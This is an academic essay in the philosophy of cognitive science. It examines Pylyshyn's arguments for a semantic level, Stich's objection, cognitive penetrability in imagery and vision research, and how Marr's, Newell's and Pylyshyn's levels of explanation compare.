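Kim's paper also points to a weakness in step 2. Kim held that within one type of physical structure, each mental state has a physical state that occurs exactly when it does. Pylyshyn's examples show that the stimuli vary physically, but not that the brain states they produce vary. In his colour example, a light can look yellow because it has a wavelength of 580 nanometres or because it mixes wavelengths of 530 and 650. Adding red light gives orange in both cases, and Pylyshyn concludes that the law of mixing concerns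 how lights look, whatever their wavelengths. But physically different lights look the same because they have the same effect on the eye's three kinds of colour receptor, so a physiologist can state the law in terms of receptors.

Everyone who reads a recruiting poster, however it is worded, may end up in the same kind of neural state. Campbell thinks physics would probably miss psychology's generalizations, but that it is an open empirical question whether neuroscience would, at least for organisms as opposed to machines. Step 2 is therefore much safer as a claim about all possible thinkers than about human beings.

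### Stich's objection

The philosopher Stephen Stich accepted that psychology needs something more abstract than physics, but thought that uninterpreted symbols were enough. As Campbell explains, Stich's Syntactic Theory of Mind, published in 1983, treats mental states as relations to strings of symbols, regardless of what the strings mean. If Pylyshyn is right that symbols cause things through their form, it should be possible to write the laws of psychology in terms of form alone.

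Campbell retells the story of the witness in terms of strings. Let F be the string that Pylyshyn would interpret as "there has been an accident", and H the string he would interpret as "I help". Seeing the crash puts the pedestrian into the B state, which Pylyshyn would call believing, with F. The pedestrian is already in the D state, which Pylyshyn would call desiring, with the string "if F then H". The system's rules then put him into the D state with H, and further strings lead to the dialling. Cries for help or a passer-by's report would also have produced F, so this account covers the whole open-ended class of stimuli without mentioning content. Campbell therefore grants steps 1 to 3 and disputes step 4.

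Pylyshyn had replied to this suggestion in 1980, before Stich's book appeared. He imagined a woman called Mary running out of a smoke-filled building. She would also have run if she had heard the alarm, or if someone had phoned to say the building was on fire. He argued that a theory that mentions only strings doesn't explain why the same string should appear in such a strange collection of circumstances, or why it should lead to leaving the building. Mary interprets each of these circumstances as a fire, and that is what they have in common.

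Campbell finds this reply unconvincing. Mary's senses and her other mental states explain why the string appears, and they would also have to explain why the belief appears. Saying that she interprets all these events as fires only repeats that they all make her believe there is a fire. Campbell is right about Mary, but the objection is weaker against the poster example. The meaning of an English sentence does not depend on how one particular reader reacts to it, so a psychologist can write a new wording and predict its effect before anyone has read it.

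Patricia Churchland suggested a more precise advantage of describing beliefs by their content. When a computer comes into view, a person typically comes to believe that there is a computer in front of them. The same noun describes the scene and the belief, so one rule covers a great many cases. A theory that treated beliefs as uninterpreted strings would need a separate entry for each object. Stich answered that the rule fails for people whose other beliefs are unlike ours. Someone who has never heard of computers will not believe that one is in the room. Anthropologists reported that the Nuer of East Africa believed that a cucumber used in certain rituals was an ox. These cases limit the rule, but Fodor's account allows laws with exceptions, and a theory of strings would also have to explain why people respond differently to the same cucumber.

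The dispute depends most on whether each content has only one code. If it does, every law about content has an exact counterpart about strings, and step 4 fails. Pylyshyn wrote in 1984 that there is generally more than one way to represent something. Campbell replies with a dilemma. If two codes for the same belief work differently, people who share the belief will behave differently, and the law about content will fail. If they work the same way, there is no reason to count them as two.

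Suppose one calculator works in decimal and turns 7 and 5 into 12, while another works in binary and turns 111 and 101 into 1100. The difference in code affects how the machines work and may affect their speed, but both produce twelve. A rule about the shapes of decimal numerals does not apply to the binary machine. The generalization that covers both machines, that each gives the sum of its inputs, refers to the numbers the numerals represent.

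Stich's objection therefore holds for a single system with one code for each content, but not for a class of systems that use different codes. Psychologists who build computer models usually work on one system at a time, and LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* doubts that the semantic level is distinct from the symbolic one in practice, because modellers design the formal rules to produce sensible results. The 1980 wording of the proprietary vocabulary hypothesis mentions only symbols and algorithms, which fits Stich's position well.

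### Is content real, or only indispensable?

Even if all four steps are right, someone may ask why missing a generalization is a problem. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) distinguishes two claims that people take the multiple realizability argument to refute. The first is that physics can explain every individual event that the special sciences explain, and the second is that it can explain every one of their laws. Pylyshyn's step 3 concedes the first. Campbell concludes that "capturing generalizations" is only a pragmatic requirement, a matter of what people find satisfying in an explanation, and that it is hard to know when such requirements are justified.

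Fodor and Pylyshyn both wanted more than this. Fodor wrote that special sciences exist "because of the way the world is put together" and would still exist if particles were large enough to watch. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) gives beliefs and representations the same status in cognitive science that atoms and molecules have in physics, but admits that the evidence for them is far more tentative.

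The counterfactuals give some support to this realism, because the same versions of the story would end in a call for help even if no one ever grouped them together. The regularity is therefore not just a product of human convenience. Still, a being with unlimited time could calculate from physics what the pedestrian would do in every version, including the one with the television crew, without using the idea of an accident.

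The claim that the pedestrian's internal states really have content needs a further argument. For one person, or for one species with similar brains, a theory of strings or of neural states might pick out the same cases. Content becomes hard to replace only when a generalization has to cover systems with different codes and different physical parts. Even then, the argument shows that content is real only if we also assume that we should believe in whatever our best theory requires. Physicists had a better reason to believe in atoms, because several independent methods of counting them gave nearly the same number. Pylyshyn's examples offer no independent way to find out what the pedestrian believes, because the evidence is what he does and what has happened to him, which the belief is supposed to connect.

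## How does cognitive penetrability separate thought from fixed mechanism?

The semantic level explains what people do by what they believe and want, but much of what happens in a person cannot be explained this way. For example, pupils narrow in bright light whatever the person believes. Pylyshyn therefore needed a way to tell which processes to explain by beliefs and goals and which by fixed mechanism. His main test was cognitive penetrability. A process is cognitively penetrable if its operation changes in a logically coherent way with the system's beliefs or goals, and Pylyshyn held that such a process cannot belong to the fixed mechanism.

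### Why the choice of basic operations matters

A psychologist who models a chess player with a program has to choose the program's basic operations, the steps that the model does not explain further. With no limits on the choice, "find the winning move" could be one of them. The program would then match a strong player's moves without explaining how the player finds them. Even with smaller operations, a psychologist who can add or adjust them after seeing the data can make the model fit whatever people do. In the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), Pylyshyn remarked that a theory with as many free parameters as data points explains nothing.

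The functional architecture is the fixed set of basic operations and resources on which a mind's algorithms run. Every algorithm depends on one. Hash coding, for example, finds an entry in a table by calculating its location from its name. On a computer that can go straight to a location, the number of steps stays about the same as the table grows. A Turing machine can only move along its tape, and Pylyshyn says that its steps would increase with the square of the number of entries. He concludes that the Turing machine does not run the hash-coding algorithm directly but simulates another machine that does.

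A calculator and a child who adds correctly are weakly equivalent, meaning they give the same answers to the same sums. They are strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm. To explain how the child adds, a psychologist needs a strongly equivalent model, and can't know that a model is strongly equivalent without independent evidence about the child's architecture.

### Looking for hidden steps

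An operation is not basic if the mind goes through intermediate representational states, such as partial results, while performing it. Newell and Simon looked for these states by asking people to think aloud as they solved problems. People leave out some steps and invent others afterwards, so a gap in a report doesn't show that an operation is basic. Researchers can also infer hidden steps from mistakes. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton found that children's apparently random subtraction errors made sense if the children were following many small rules, some of them faulty.

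Timing offers another test. Two processes are complexity equivalent if the time or other resources they use vary in the same way with the input. The total time doesn't matter, since one machine may simply be faster. If the processes take times T₁(x) and T₂(x) on input x, there should be constants a > 0 and b such that

T₂(x) = a T₁(x) + b

for every input. A copy of the stroke-adding machine built from slower parts passes this test. A machine that looks up every sum in a stored table, taking one step each time, fails it, because the stroke-adding machine takes longer for larger numbers. By the same reasoning, a basic operation has to use the same resources whatever its input. A process that repeats a step more often for longer inputs is not basic.

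Simon drew a similar distinction for representations in a chapter of *Perception and Cognition* (Savage, 1978). If one line divides a rectangle into two squares and another joins opposite corners, someone could find out whether the lines cross by proving a theorem from axioms, solving two equations or looking at a drawing. The axioms, equations and drawing contain the same information, but most people get the answer from the drawing with far less work. Simon called representations computationally equivalent only if drawing the same inference from each takes about the same amount of computation.

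Saul Sternberg's 1966 memory experiment is a standard example of using response times to study a mental process. People memorized a few letters, such as G, A, F and T, and then pressed one button if a letter on a screen was in the set and another if it was not. Each extra letter in the set added about the same amount of time, which suggests that people check the letters one by one, although it doesn't feel like a search. If they stopped at a match, they would check an average of 2.5 letters out of four before a "yes" and all four before a "no", so each extra letter would add half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no". Sternberg found that it added the same amount to both. Pylyshyn takes this as evidence that people check the whole set even after finding a match.

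Anderson had argued in 1978 that behaviour alone cannot decide between models that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn replied that different pieces of behaviour play different roles. A model should produce the button press as its output, but the time taken is a clue to how many steps came before it. A program that calculated the expected reaction time and printed it beside the answer would fit the data without explaining them. Timing can also be a misleading clue, for example when a computer has to wait for a disk arm to move. Different algorithms may also produce the same pattern of timing, so complexity equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

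### The box that emits pulses

Pylyshyn imagined finding a sealed box that sends out electrical pulses, some single and some in pairs. A pair of short pulses nearly always comes before a single one. The order reverses only after the sequence long, short, long, short. An engineer could easily build a second box that does the same, and might conclude that the pattern reflects how the first one is wired.

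The box transmits English words in Morse code. A single short pulse stands for *e*, a pair for *i* and the longer signal for *c*, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmits German words instead, the pattern disappears, even though the wiring is unchanged. Watching the box in its usual surroundings would never have revealed that the pattern depends on the words being sent.

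People show regularities of the same kind. In "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it", most readers take "he" to be John. If they learn that John had promised Fred the book as a reward for finishing it, they take "he" to be Fred. The way readers assign pronouns is cognitively penetrable because the new reading follows sensibly from the new belief. A theory of how they do it therefore has to include what they know.

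In Pylyshyn's theory, the architecture must stay fixed while beliefs vary. If its basic operations changed whenever someone learned something, they could not help explain how learning changes behaviour. Pylyshyn did allow the architecture to change through illness, drugs, growing up or long practice.

### Why a racing heart does not count

Believing that something dangerous is near causes fear, which makes the heart beat faster. Critics offered this as a counterexample to the penetrability criterion, because the belief changes the heart rate even though the heart doesn't reason. Pylyshyn answered that penetration requires a logical connection between the content of the belief and the change it produces. Someone who believes "the building is on fire" can sensibly conclude "I should leave", but their faster pulse is not a conclusion drawn from that belief.

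He worked through a similar case, in which someone hears that the tax authorities plan an audit and their stomach secretes acid. But a person who kept perfect records might stay calm, and so might one who wrongly believed that auditors give prizes for the best-kept books. Pylyshyn therefore divided the process into parts. The person infers a threat from the news and their other beliefs, and this part is penetrable. The resulting mental state then reliably triggers the acid secretion through a fixed link, which he called a transducer, and chemistry explains the effect on digestion.

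The same division applies when someone decides to take a drug that alters the brain. The decision depends on beliefs, but the drug's effects depend on its chemistry, whatever the person thought it would do. Without the requirement of logical coherence, nearly every process in the body would count as penetrable, and the test could not distinguish thought from fixed mechanism.

### Scanning an imagined map

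Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser (1978) had people memorize a map of a fictional island with seven marked places. With the map out of sight, people focused on one place in their mental image, heard the name of another and pressed a button when they could "see" it. They took longer when the places were farther apart, and the correlation between distance and response time across the 21 pairs of places was .97.

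Most researchers concluded that a mental image has distances in it, as a picture does. A description doesn't, since the phrase "ten miles apart" is not ten times as long as "one mile apart". In *The medium and the message in mental imagery*, Kosslyn (1981) developed this idea into a theory that images are temporary structures in a spatial medium, and that the mind generates them from more abstract information in long-term memory.

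Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, argued that the map result is more like the pattern in the pulses, even though by the timing test it looks like good evidence about the architecture. People asked to imagine looking from one place to another reproduce what they think real looking would be like, including the extra time for longer distances. They do this from tacit knowledge, which people can use even if they can't state it. If someone asked to imagine a whole performance of the *Minute Waltz* takes about a minute, that shows only that they know how long the piece lasts, since finishing in ten seconds would not be doing what was asked.

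Pylyshyn had tested this explanation in experiments he reported in 1981. In one, he and Liam Bannon used a real map with a light at each place. People switched the lights on and off, and one light went out at the moment another came on. They then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next place lit up. The time they took was unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people focused on one place in their image, turned to a second, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first. Distance again had no effect on the time they took. Pylyshyn concluded that scanning is cognitively penetrable and that a fixed spatial medium cannot fully explain it.

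These results show that people can use an image of a map without taking longer over longer distances. They are weaker evidence that tacit knowledge explains the original effect. The new instructions gave people a different task, and Kosslyn could answer that they had jumped between places instead of scanning. People may be able to choose whether to scan even if their beliefs don't affect how fast they scan. A closer test would keep the task the same and change only what people believe about how long looking takes.

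### Kosslyn's side of the dispute

Picture theorists looked for effects that people could not have produced from knowledge. In one of Kosslyn's examples, people imagine a yellow filter overlapping a blue one. Some report "seeing" a different colour from the one they give when simply asked what would happen. Pylyshyn replied that people can draw on different knowledge when the question is worded differently. He also pointed out that they can imagine the overlap in any colour they like, so the medium does not fix the colour.

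Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan asked people to predict the results of imagery experiments, including scanning, and the predictions were often wrong. Pylyshyn answered that this tested people's theories of psychology rather than the relevant knowledge, which is of how things look. The distinction is fair, since someone may know what it is like to look across a map without being able to predict an experiment about it.

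Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker found a more difficult case. People judged whether an arrow pointed at a dot. They took longer when the dot was farther away, as they had predicted, but also when it was at the shortest distance, which they had not predicted. Pylyshyn suggested that some other mechanism, perhaps crowding of attention, caused the extra delay. He accepted that tacit knowledge might not fully explain such cases, but denied that the rest of the explanation had to involve a special medium for images.

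Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) objected that tacit knowledge is at best a partial explanation of imagery, and that Pylyshyn had not made clear what theory he was proposing. They considered evidence from the brain crucial. In a later exchange, Pylyshyn denied that cortical activity maps properties of an imagined object, such as its size, onto space.

The complaint about the missing theory is partly justified. Pylyshyn defended the "null hypothesis" that thinking in images uses the same mechanisms as other thinking, with a different subject matter, but admitted that he didn't believe it in his "heart of hearts". His explanation is also flexible. People take longer to report a mouse's whiskers when they imagine the mouse as tiny. Pylyshyn attributed this to their knowledge that small things are hard to see. He knew of no one who had compared a large, blurred image with a small, sharp one,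 and he argued that a result unlike real seeing would suggest that people had misunderstood the instructions. If results that resemble seeing reflect tacit knowledge and all others reflect misunderstanding, no result could count against the explanation. The scanning experiments therefore give little support to a spatial medium, but they don't establish Pylyshyn's alternative either.

### Is early vision impenetrable?

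Seeing was a harder case for Pylyshyn, because many psychologists thought that beliefs and desires affect it throughout. In 1947 Jerome Bruner published evidence that a person's values and needs influence what they see, and about 300 experiments followed in the next decade. Poor children overestimated the size of coins more than richer children did. People needed a longer glimpse to recognize a black ace of hearts than an ordinary playing card.

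Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, accepted that knowledge affects what people take themselves to be seeing, but argued that thought has this influence only before or after early vision, the part of the visual system that works out depth, motion and the shapes of surfaces. Thought can act beforehand by directing attention, or afterwards, when a person recognizes the shape as someone they know.

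Pylyshyn's simplest evidence comes from familiar illusions, in which what people see stays the same even when their beliefs change. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The Ames room is a distorted room that makes a person on one side look much bigger than a person on the other, even to a viewer who helped build it.

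However, a viewer might have access to the right belief and still see the illusion if the visual evidence outweighed it. Gaetano Kanizsa's drawings provide better evidence, because what people see in them differs from what they would infer by reasoning. In one drawing, a shape partly covers another, with complete octagons on either side. Anyone reasoning from the neighbours would guess that the covered shape is also an octagon, but Pylyshyn reports that people see a more complicated and irregular shape continuing behind the cover.

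Early vision can seem to use knowledge of the world. Marr and Poggio's rules for matching the two eyes' images, for example, rely on facts about physical surfaces. Pylyshyn regarded such constraints as built into the visual system, which applies them whatever the viewer believes about the scene, so their use does not count as cognitive penetration. Influences from one part of early vision on another do not count either, even if they run from later stages back to earlier ones.

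### The objection from attention

Pylyshyn placed attention outside early vision, but later experiments made this position hard to defend. Gross (2017), in *Cognitive Penetration and Attention*, quotes Marisa Carrasco's review of 25 years of research, which concluded that attention affects contrast sensitivity, spatial resolution and the processing of motion. Critics argued that if attention acts at every stage, and people can direct it according to their beliefs and goals, then thought can influence every substantial part of vision.

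Gross defends Pylyshyn's conclusion without his claim about where attention acts. In a simple model, a visual process takes a sensory signal s and an attentional weight a, and produces a percept p:

f(s, a) = p

The weight changes what the person sees but gives no reason to think the percept is correct. Gross compares it to switching on a light, which may let someone see a red object but isn't evidence that the object is red.

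In a more awkward case, someone believes there is something red on the left, attends to the left for that reason and sees something red. The belief and the percept now match in content. Gross replies that the visual system still does not use the belief, which only led the person to attend to the left.

The reply works under Pylyshyn's definition of penetration, but it defends a narrower claim than the one he made in 1999. Under the narrower claim, thought could alter how early vision works at every stage, as long as it never supplied vision with a premise. Someone who wants to know whether two observers with different theories can see the same thing may care about any such influence. Gross accepts that other definitions of penetration may suit other questions.

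### Perception or judgment?

Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl's *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016) argued that the hundreds of reported effects of thought on seeing had other explanations. Many experiments, for example, had measured what people judged or remembered, or what they guessed the experimenter wanted, instead of how things looked.

One of their tests takes its name from El Greco, who painted unusually elongated figures. A defect in his eyes can't explain the elongation, as was popularly thought, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas too. The two distortions would have cancelled out, leaving the painted figures with normal proportions. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that people who recall a bad deed see a room as darker. They had people match the room's brightness to a grey patch instead of rating it with a number. If guilt darkened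 vision, it would darken the patch as well, and the effect should vanish. The effect remained, so it probably came from people's judgments.

This is strong evidence against particular experiments, but it can't show that penetration never occurs. Their treatment of attention as a filter on what vision receives also doesn't answer critics who find attention at every stage of vision. Gross notes that the filtering may happen inside early vision.

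Memory for colour is a better candidate for penetration than mood or attention, because the belief that bananas are yellow bears on what colour a particular banana is. In some experiments, people who adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey made it slightly blue, as if to cancel a yellow tint. J. J. Valenti and Firestone (2019) tested this by asking people to pick the odd colour out of three objects. If knowledge tinted a bluish banana yellow, the banana should have looked the same colour as a grey disc beside it, but people could still tell which object was actually a different colour.

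Even if the tint is genuine, belief might not be its source. Years of seeing yellow bananas could have set up an association within the visual system. To check this with Pylyshyn's test, an experimenter could convince people that a certain shop sells only blue bananas and see whether the tint changed accordingly.

### How good a test is it?

A coherent change in behaviour is good evidence that beliefs matter somewhere in the process, but it doesn't show where. Pylyshyn admitted that an experimenter observes only the whole person, who is certainly penetrable. If new instructions change the time someone takes to scan an image, they may have changed the person's choice of strategy without affecting the scanning mechanism. Penetrability therefore rules an operation out of the architecture only if an experiment has isolated that operation.

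Impenetrability is not sufficient to show that an operation belongs to the fixed architecture. Some beliefs survive all evidence against them, and Pylyshyn noted that people often don't change their minds just because someone tells them they are wrong. A delay that no instruction could remove might come from the eyes or from memory, in which case it would not be evidence about a medium for images. Impenetrability is necessary only because Pylyshyn defined the architecture as whatever stays fixed when beliefs change. Experiments can test whether a particular process, such as stereo vision, fits that definition, but they cannot test the definition itself.

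The test can also look circular, since applying it requires a judgment about which influences are the right sort. Pylyshyn replied that psychologists make this judgment in every experiment when they assume that people respond to the meaning of the instructions and not to their loudness. He wanted to use such clear cases to settle the unclear ones. This approach is reasonable when the experimenter states the belief and its expected effect beforehand. For example, an experimenter could predict that someone who learns how colour filters combine will start to imagine green where the yellow and blue ones overlap. The test becomes circular when the only evidence for a tacit belief is the behaviour that the belief is supposed to explain, as in some of Pylyshyn's accounts of imagery.

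The timing and penetrability tests for a basic operation may disagree. Marr and Poggio's first stereo network takes more rounds for some patterns than for others, so stereo matching fails the timing test. But the viewer's beliefs don't affect the network, so by the penetrability test all of those rounds could belong to the architecture. Pylyshyn acknowledged in 1984 that the two tests may not identify the same level. In his 1999 account, early vision carries out complex computations and is fixed only in the sense that beliefs and goals cannot alter them.

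## Do the three frameworks describe the same levels?

Pylyshyn's timing and penetrability tests may pick out different levels even within his own theory, so it would be surprising if he, Marr and Newell had all arrived at the same three levels. Many writers still treat the frameworks as one scheme. *Levelling the Field*, a section of Dawson's textbook on LibreTexts, credits Marr and Pylyshyn with a single "tri-level hypothesis", a name Pylyshyn used for his own levels. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) also includes Newell and calls the levels "strikingly similar" to Marr's.

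### The usual mapping

| | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Computational | Knowledge | Semantic |
| Middle | Algorithmic | Symbol | Symbolic |
| Bottom | Implementational | Register-transfer, logic, circuit and device | Physical or biological |

The top row has some documentary support. In his 1998 class notes, Pylyshyn calls his top level the "knowledge or semantic level", as if Newell's term and his own were interchangeable. Newell thanked Pylyshyn in his address, but this is weaker evidence, because he also thanked eight other people, remarked that their advice was "not necessarily compatible", and cited no work by Pylyshyn or Marr. He did compare his theory with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, and thought that he and Dennett were both trying to describe exactly the same class of systems.

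Marr and Newell also likened their top levels to Chomsky's idea of competence, which is what speakers know of their language, leaving aside lapses of memory and attention. Both levels therefore describe what a system can do in principle and ignore the limits on its processing. The comparison with competence is imperfect, because knowing a grammar does not involve having a goal.

Explanations at all three top levels also refer to things outside the system. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, notes that Pylyshyn's semantic explanations refer to things that are not part of the internal state, such as numbers or someone's need for help. Marr looked to the system's surroundings to explain why a computation is useful, and Newell defined knowledge by what it allows an agent to do in its environment.

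### Functions, goals and content

Marr's top level can apply to a process that has no beliefs or goals. Bechtel and Shagrir give the example of his theory of edge detection, in which early vision finds the places where the second derivative of brightness crosses zero. Suppose the brightness along a row of an image is 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8. The differences between neighbours are 0, 1, 4, 1, 0, and the differences between those are 1, 3, −3, −1. These second differences change sign between the 3 and the 7 in the original row, where brightness rises fastest. Such places are worth finding because the light that surfaces reflect often changes sharply at the boundary of an object.

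In Bechtel and Shagrir's account, the computational level explains why a function suits its task by showing that the system's operations mirror a relation in the world. Their eye-movement network turns signals for velocity into signals for position. Let s be the incoming signals, F the network's operation on them, and G the integral that relates the eye's velocity to its change of position. If m assigns to each signal the velocity or position it stands for, then

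m(F(s)) = G(m(s))

The condition for a logic gate, φ(F(v)) = G(φ(v)), has the same form. But φ only sorts a circuit's voltages into 0s and 1s, whereas m connects the network's signals to the movements of an eye. Newell's computer levels don't include a connection of that kind.

Bechtel and Shagrir acknowledge that the match is never exact and that Marr did not explicitly discuss such correspondences. Still, a complete account of the network's neurons and wiring would not explain why integration, rather than multiplication, moves the eye to the right place. This is a good reason to prefer their reading to the common one, on which the computational level only states what needs explaining.

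Newell's top level requires an agent that selects actions to reach its goals. He allowed knowledge-level descriptions of simple components, so an observer could say that the eye-movement network has the goal of tracking the eye's position. But applying the principle of rationality to the network would add no predictions beyond those we can already make from the integral, because the network has no alternative actions to choose between.

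Marr and Newell also treat ideal behaviour differently in defining these two levels. Bechtel and Shagrir contrast Marr's theories with Bayesian models of the mind, which use probability theory to work out how a rational agent should update its beliefs. A Bayesian modeller describes the function a mind should compute and assumes the real mind comes close. Marr wanted to describe the function the system actually computes, even if in idealized form. Newell is closer to the Bayesians, because his observer works out what a rational agent would do and treats the real system as an approximation to it.

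Pylyshyn's semantic level includes processes that are not rational choices. He describes a wire figure that can look like either a cube or a pyramid with its top cut off. Viewers who see a particular edge as part of the nearest face will also see the adjoining edge that way, and will then probably see a cube. This holds whether the figure is made of drawn lines or of dots that stand out because they jiggle. Viewers don't see a cube in order to achieve a goal, so Newell's principle does not apply. But the regularity still belongs to the semantic level, because it concerns how viewers represent the edges.

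This broad definition complicates Pylyshyn's own scheme. He assigned early vision to the fixed mechanism because he held that beliefs cannot alter it. Yet early vision works with representations of edges and surfaces, so the same process can need a semantic description and still be cognitively impenetrable.

### Information between function and algorithm

In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Peacocke (1986) proposed a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational level (level 1) and algorithmic level (level 2). It specifies the information that an algorithm draws on.

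Suppose three programs give the day of the week for any date from 1901 to 2099. The first looks up the date in a stored calendar. The second stores the weekday of 1 January 1901, the lengths of the months and the rule that every fourth year is a leap year, and counts forward. The third uses the same rule and month lengths but counts back from the end of 2099. All three compute the same function with different algorithms. At level 1.5, the two counting programs belong together because they draw on almost the same information, while the first program draws on a list of separate facts.

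As long as the questions are limited to those years, these programs all select the same answers, so Newell's knowledge level does not distinguish them. Pylyshyn's semantic level does, because the programs represent different things. So even descriptions that ignore codes and procedures can differ in how detailed they are, which the mapping's top row does not show.

### The architecture has no fixed place

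The bottom row has a similar problem. Varma matches Marr's implementational level with Newell's device level, but describes this level as the source of the mind's basic operations. In Newell's hierarchy, those operations come from the register-transfer level, three steps above the device level.

Pylyshyn put these operations in the functional architecture, between the symbolic and physical levels. Dawson makes the architecture a fourth level and illustrates it with research on memory. Richard Conrad studied which items people confuse in short-term memory and concluded that people store the items by sound. This finding is about the architecture and would hold whatever tissue stored the items. Evidence about the tissue came from Henry Molaison. His memory deficits after surgeons removed his hippocampus supported a physical separation between short-term and long-term memory.

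Dawson's extra level resembles the separate level of mechanisms that Marr dropped after 1976. Here the frameworks differ mainly in how finely they divide the same subject matter. This difference is less serious than the one over goals and rationality.

### The chess program that cannot avoid a draw

The three frameworks can be compared by applying each to Newell's example of a chess program that can't avoid a draw because it "doesn't know about repetition." In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Suppose a program is a rook ahead. It searches a few moves forward from the current position, keeps no record of earlier positions, and always plays the same move in the same position. If it moves its rook back and forth while its opponent does the same with a king, it will lose its advantage to a draw.

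In Marr's terms, the program computes a function f(p) from the current position p to a move. But under the rules of chess, the result also depends on the history h. The same rook move may be harmless in one game and turn a win into a draw in another, where it repeats the position for the third time. The program has to play the move in both games because p is the same. It would need to compute a function f(p, h) to tell them apart.

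| Top level | Explanation of the draw | Prediction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational (Marr) | The function ignores earlier positions, which matter under the rules. | The program will play the same move whenever a position recurs. | Any goal or knowledge the program may have |
| Knowledge (Newell) | The program wants to win but does not know the repetition rule. | With the rule added, it will avoid repetition when winning and seek it when losing. | How it finds moves, and which of several acceptable ones it plays |
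| Semantic (Pylyshyn) | The program represents the pieces on the board but not the earlier positions. | Games that differ only in their history will look the same to it. | How it encodes the board |

Newell's prediction, that one new fact will have opposite effects depending on whether the program is winning, is the most informative. It also makes the strongest assumption about the program, which is that it pursues its goals consistently enough for the principle of rationality to apply.

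A draw alone does not show that the program doesn't know the rule, because it might have avoided the draw with more processing. However, a program with time to find the quickest forced checkmate would never return to an earlier position, so it could avoid this draw without knowing about repetition. If a losing program regularly missed chances to draw by threefold repetition, however long it had to think, that would be better evidence that it doesn't know the rule.

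A program may have the rule and still allow the draw. Its search may stop before it reaches the repetition, in which case more time will help, and Newell would say the program has the knowledge but lacks access to it. Or it may store the move number as part of each position, so no two records ever match. All three frameworks place that mistake in the middle row. But they differ if the program can hold only the last eight positions and so misses repetitions that are further apart. Pylyshyn would assign this limit to the functional architecture and Newell to the register-transfer system that supports the program, while Marr's scheme has no separate place for it.

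Newell and Pylyshyn may also disagree about what counts as teaching the program the rule. If someone could type in the rule and the program then sensibly changed its play, its choice of moves would pass Pylyshyn's test for cognitive penetrability. If a programmer had to rewrite the search procedure, the mechanism would have changed, and the test would give no reason to credit the program with a new belief. Newell would say that the program gained knowledge in both cases, and that in the second case the knowledge probably came from the programmer.

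### Kinds of question

McClamrock argues that Marr and Pylyshyn both conflated two ways of changing a description. One changes its grain, by dividing a part into smaller parts or grouping parts into a larger one. The other changes how much of the context it includes. For example, an air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. The valve is the same size in both places, but its function depends on what surrounds it. Going from "the cash register adds prices" to the rules for carrying digits changes both the grain and the context, because the rules divide the task into steps and don't mention prices.

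McClamrock points out that if the three levels were levels of organization, a mind could not have several layers of processing nested inside one another, as a computer does when one program runs on top of another. He sees no reason to assume that brains lack such layers. Patricia Churchland, Christof Koch and Terrence Sejnowski objected that the fit between Marr's levels and the many levels of organization in the nervous system was "poor and confusing". Dawson replies that Marr offered a method of inquiry, which researchers can apply at each of those levels.

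McClamrock develops the same idea into three questions that someone can ask at any level of organization:

- What is the structure or procedure?
- What do its parts contribute to the system as a whole?
- What carries out its basic steps?

The answer to the last question may be another program, so implementation need not be physical.

Marr's questions are compatible with Newell's computer levels, but matching them one to one is a mistake because the same questions apply at more than one level. At the logic level, the gates in the third column of an adder turn three bits into a sum bit and a carry. In context, the sum bit counts fours, and transistors carry out the operation. At the symbol level, a program adds a number to a running total. In context, the total might be an employee's pay, and register transfers carry out the addition.

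McClamrock also considers why there are three kinds of question rather than five, since an analyst could change the grain or the context and move up or down. He argues that moving down always involves a change of grain, because a description of symbols by their form has already left out their context. He says that moving up requires context, because analysts need to know what the parts do before they can group them.

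The argument about moving up is less convincing, because researchers can evidently find a larger unit by its structure and work out its function afterwards. Bechtel and Shagrir describe work by Olaf Sporns and colleagues, who looked for recurring patterns of connection between brain regions. One pattern, with a central region linked to two others, was especially common around regions with many connections. Computer modelling then showed that this pattern helps distant regions synchronize their activity.

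McClamrock applied his proposal to a dispute from 1985. The psychologist Donald Broadbent regarded a neural network model by James McClelland and David Rumelhart as an account of implementation, so he did not think it challenged the usual psychological theories, which were algorithmic. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their model was also algorithmic and therefore competed with those theories. McClamrock thought the label was not worth disputing, because a system can have algorithms at several levels of organization. Being algorithmic therefore does not by itself put the model in conflict with the usual theories, though they could still make incompatible predictions about what people do.

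Treating levels as questions works less well for Newell's and Pylyshyn's top levels. An engineer can ask what any gate contributes to a computer. But Newell's principle of rationality applies only to systems that act on knowledge and goals, and Pylyshyn's semantic level applies only to systems whose behaviour depends on what they represent. Even if the chess program meets both conditions, the adder inside the computer may meet neither.

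## What justifies saying that a computing system represents something?

Marr, Newell and Pylyshyn gave different reasons for describing a machine by what its states represent. Marr appealed to the task a system performs in its surroundings, Newell to the predictions an observer can make, and Pylyshyn to regularities in behaviour that other descriptions miss. All three need to explain why one description of this kind is right when others fit the same machinery.

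### Zero-crossings and edges

Philosophers have argued most about Marr's theory of edge detection. An early visual process receives an array of light intensities, I(x, y), with one value for each point in the image. In a model that Marr published with Ellen Hildreth in 1980, a single filtering step, ∇²G ∗ I, blurs the image and takes the second derivatives, with

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

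G is the Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that blurs the image, and σ sets the width of the blur. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives along the image's two axes. r is the distance from the filter's centre, and ∗ means applying the filter at every point. The filter gives negative weight to light within √2σ of its centre and positive weight to light farther out. The weights sum to zero, so a patch of even brightness produces zero.

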